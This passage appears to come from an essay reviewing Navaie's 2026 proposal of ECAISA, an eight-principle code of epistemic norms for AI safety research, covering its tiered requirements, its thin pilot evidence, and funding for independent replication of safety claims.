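*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) combines most of these remedies in a code of eight principles called ECAISA. The proposal draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues which, in Navaie's summary, describes the AI safety community as a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a large influence on policy for its size. Navaie wants people outside the group to be able to check its claims.

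The code sets stricter requirements for more important claims. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would normally have to meet all eight principles, including a serious attempt by an independent team to refute it. Researchers would also declare any access that outsiders lack. They could release sensitive evidence with redactions, share it only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release. A committee with at least one outside member would have to sign any such restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing it.

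Navaie's evidence that the field needs this is suggestive but thin. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The registered plan called for at least 30 papers and two coders, but Navaie coded the ten papers alone. Readers can see that shortfall because Navaie registered the plan and reported departing from it. The larger study is under way.

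In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area of research, but the table of scores gives it partial marks in three of the four areas. The two criteria that scored zero in every area were accounting for uncertainty and full reporting, which includes conflicts of interest. Navaie also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether papers that follow the code are more reliable.

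A company that adopted the code alone would bear costs that its competitors avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require the code for important safety claims, that regulators build parts of it into existing rules, and that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent findings. A lottery would choose some of the claims to test, so that companies couldn't steer checkers towards their strongest work.

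Replication is the most promising of these remedies because it addresses both bias and disbelief. A sceptic who distrusts Anthropic's researchers can look at what a rival team found. Before anyone adopts a code, funders could pay such a team to try to refute the safety findings that developers cite most often when they release a model. The developer would have to let the team use the same model, and the team should publish any refusal.
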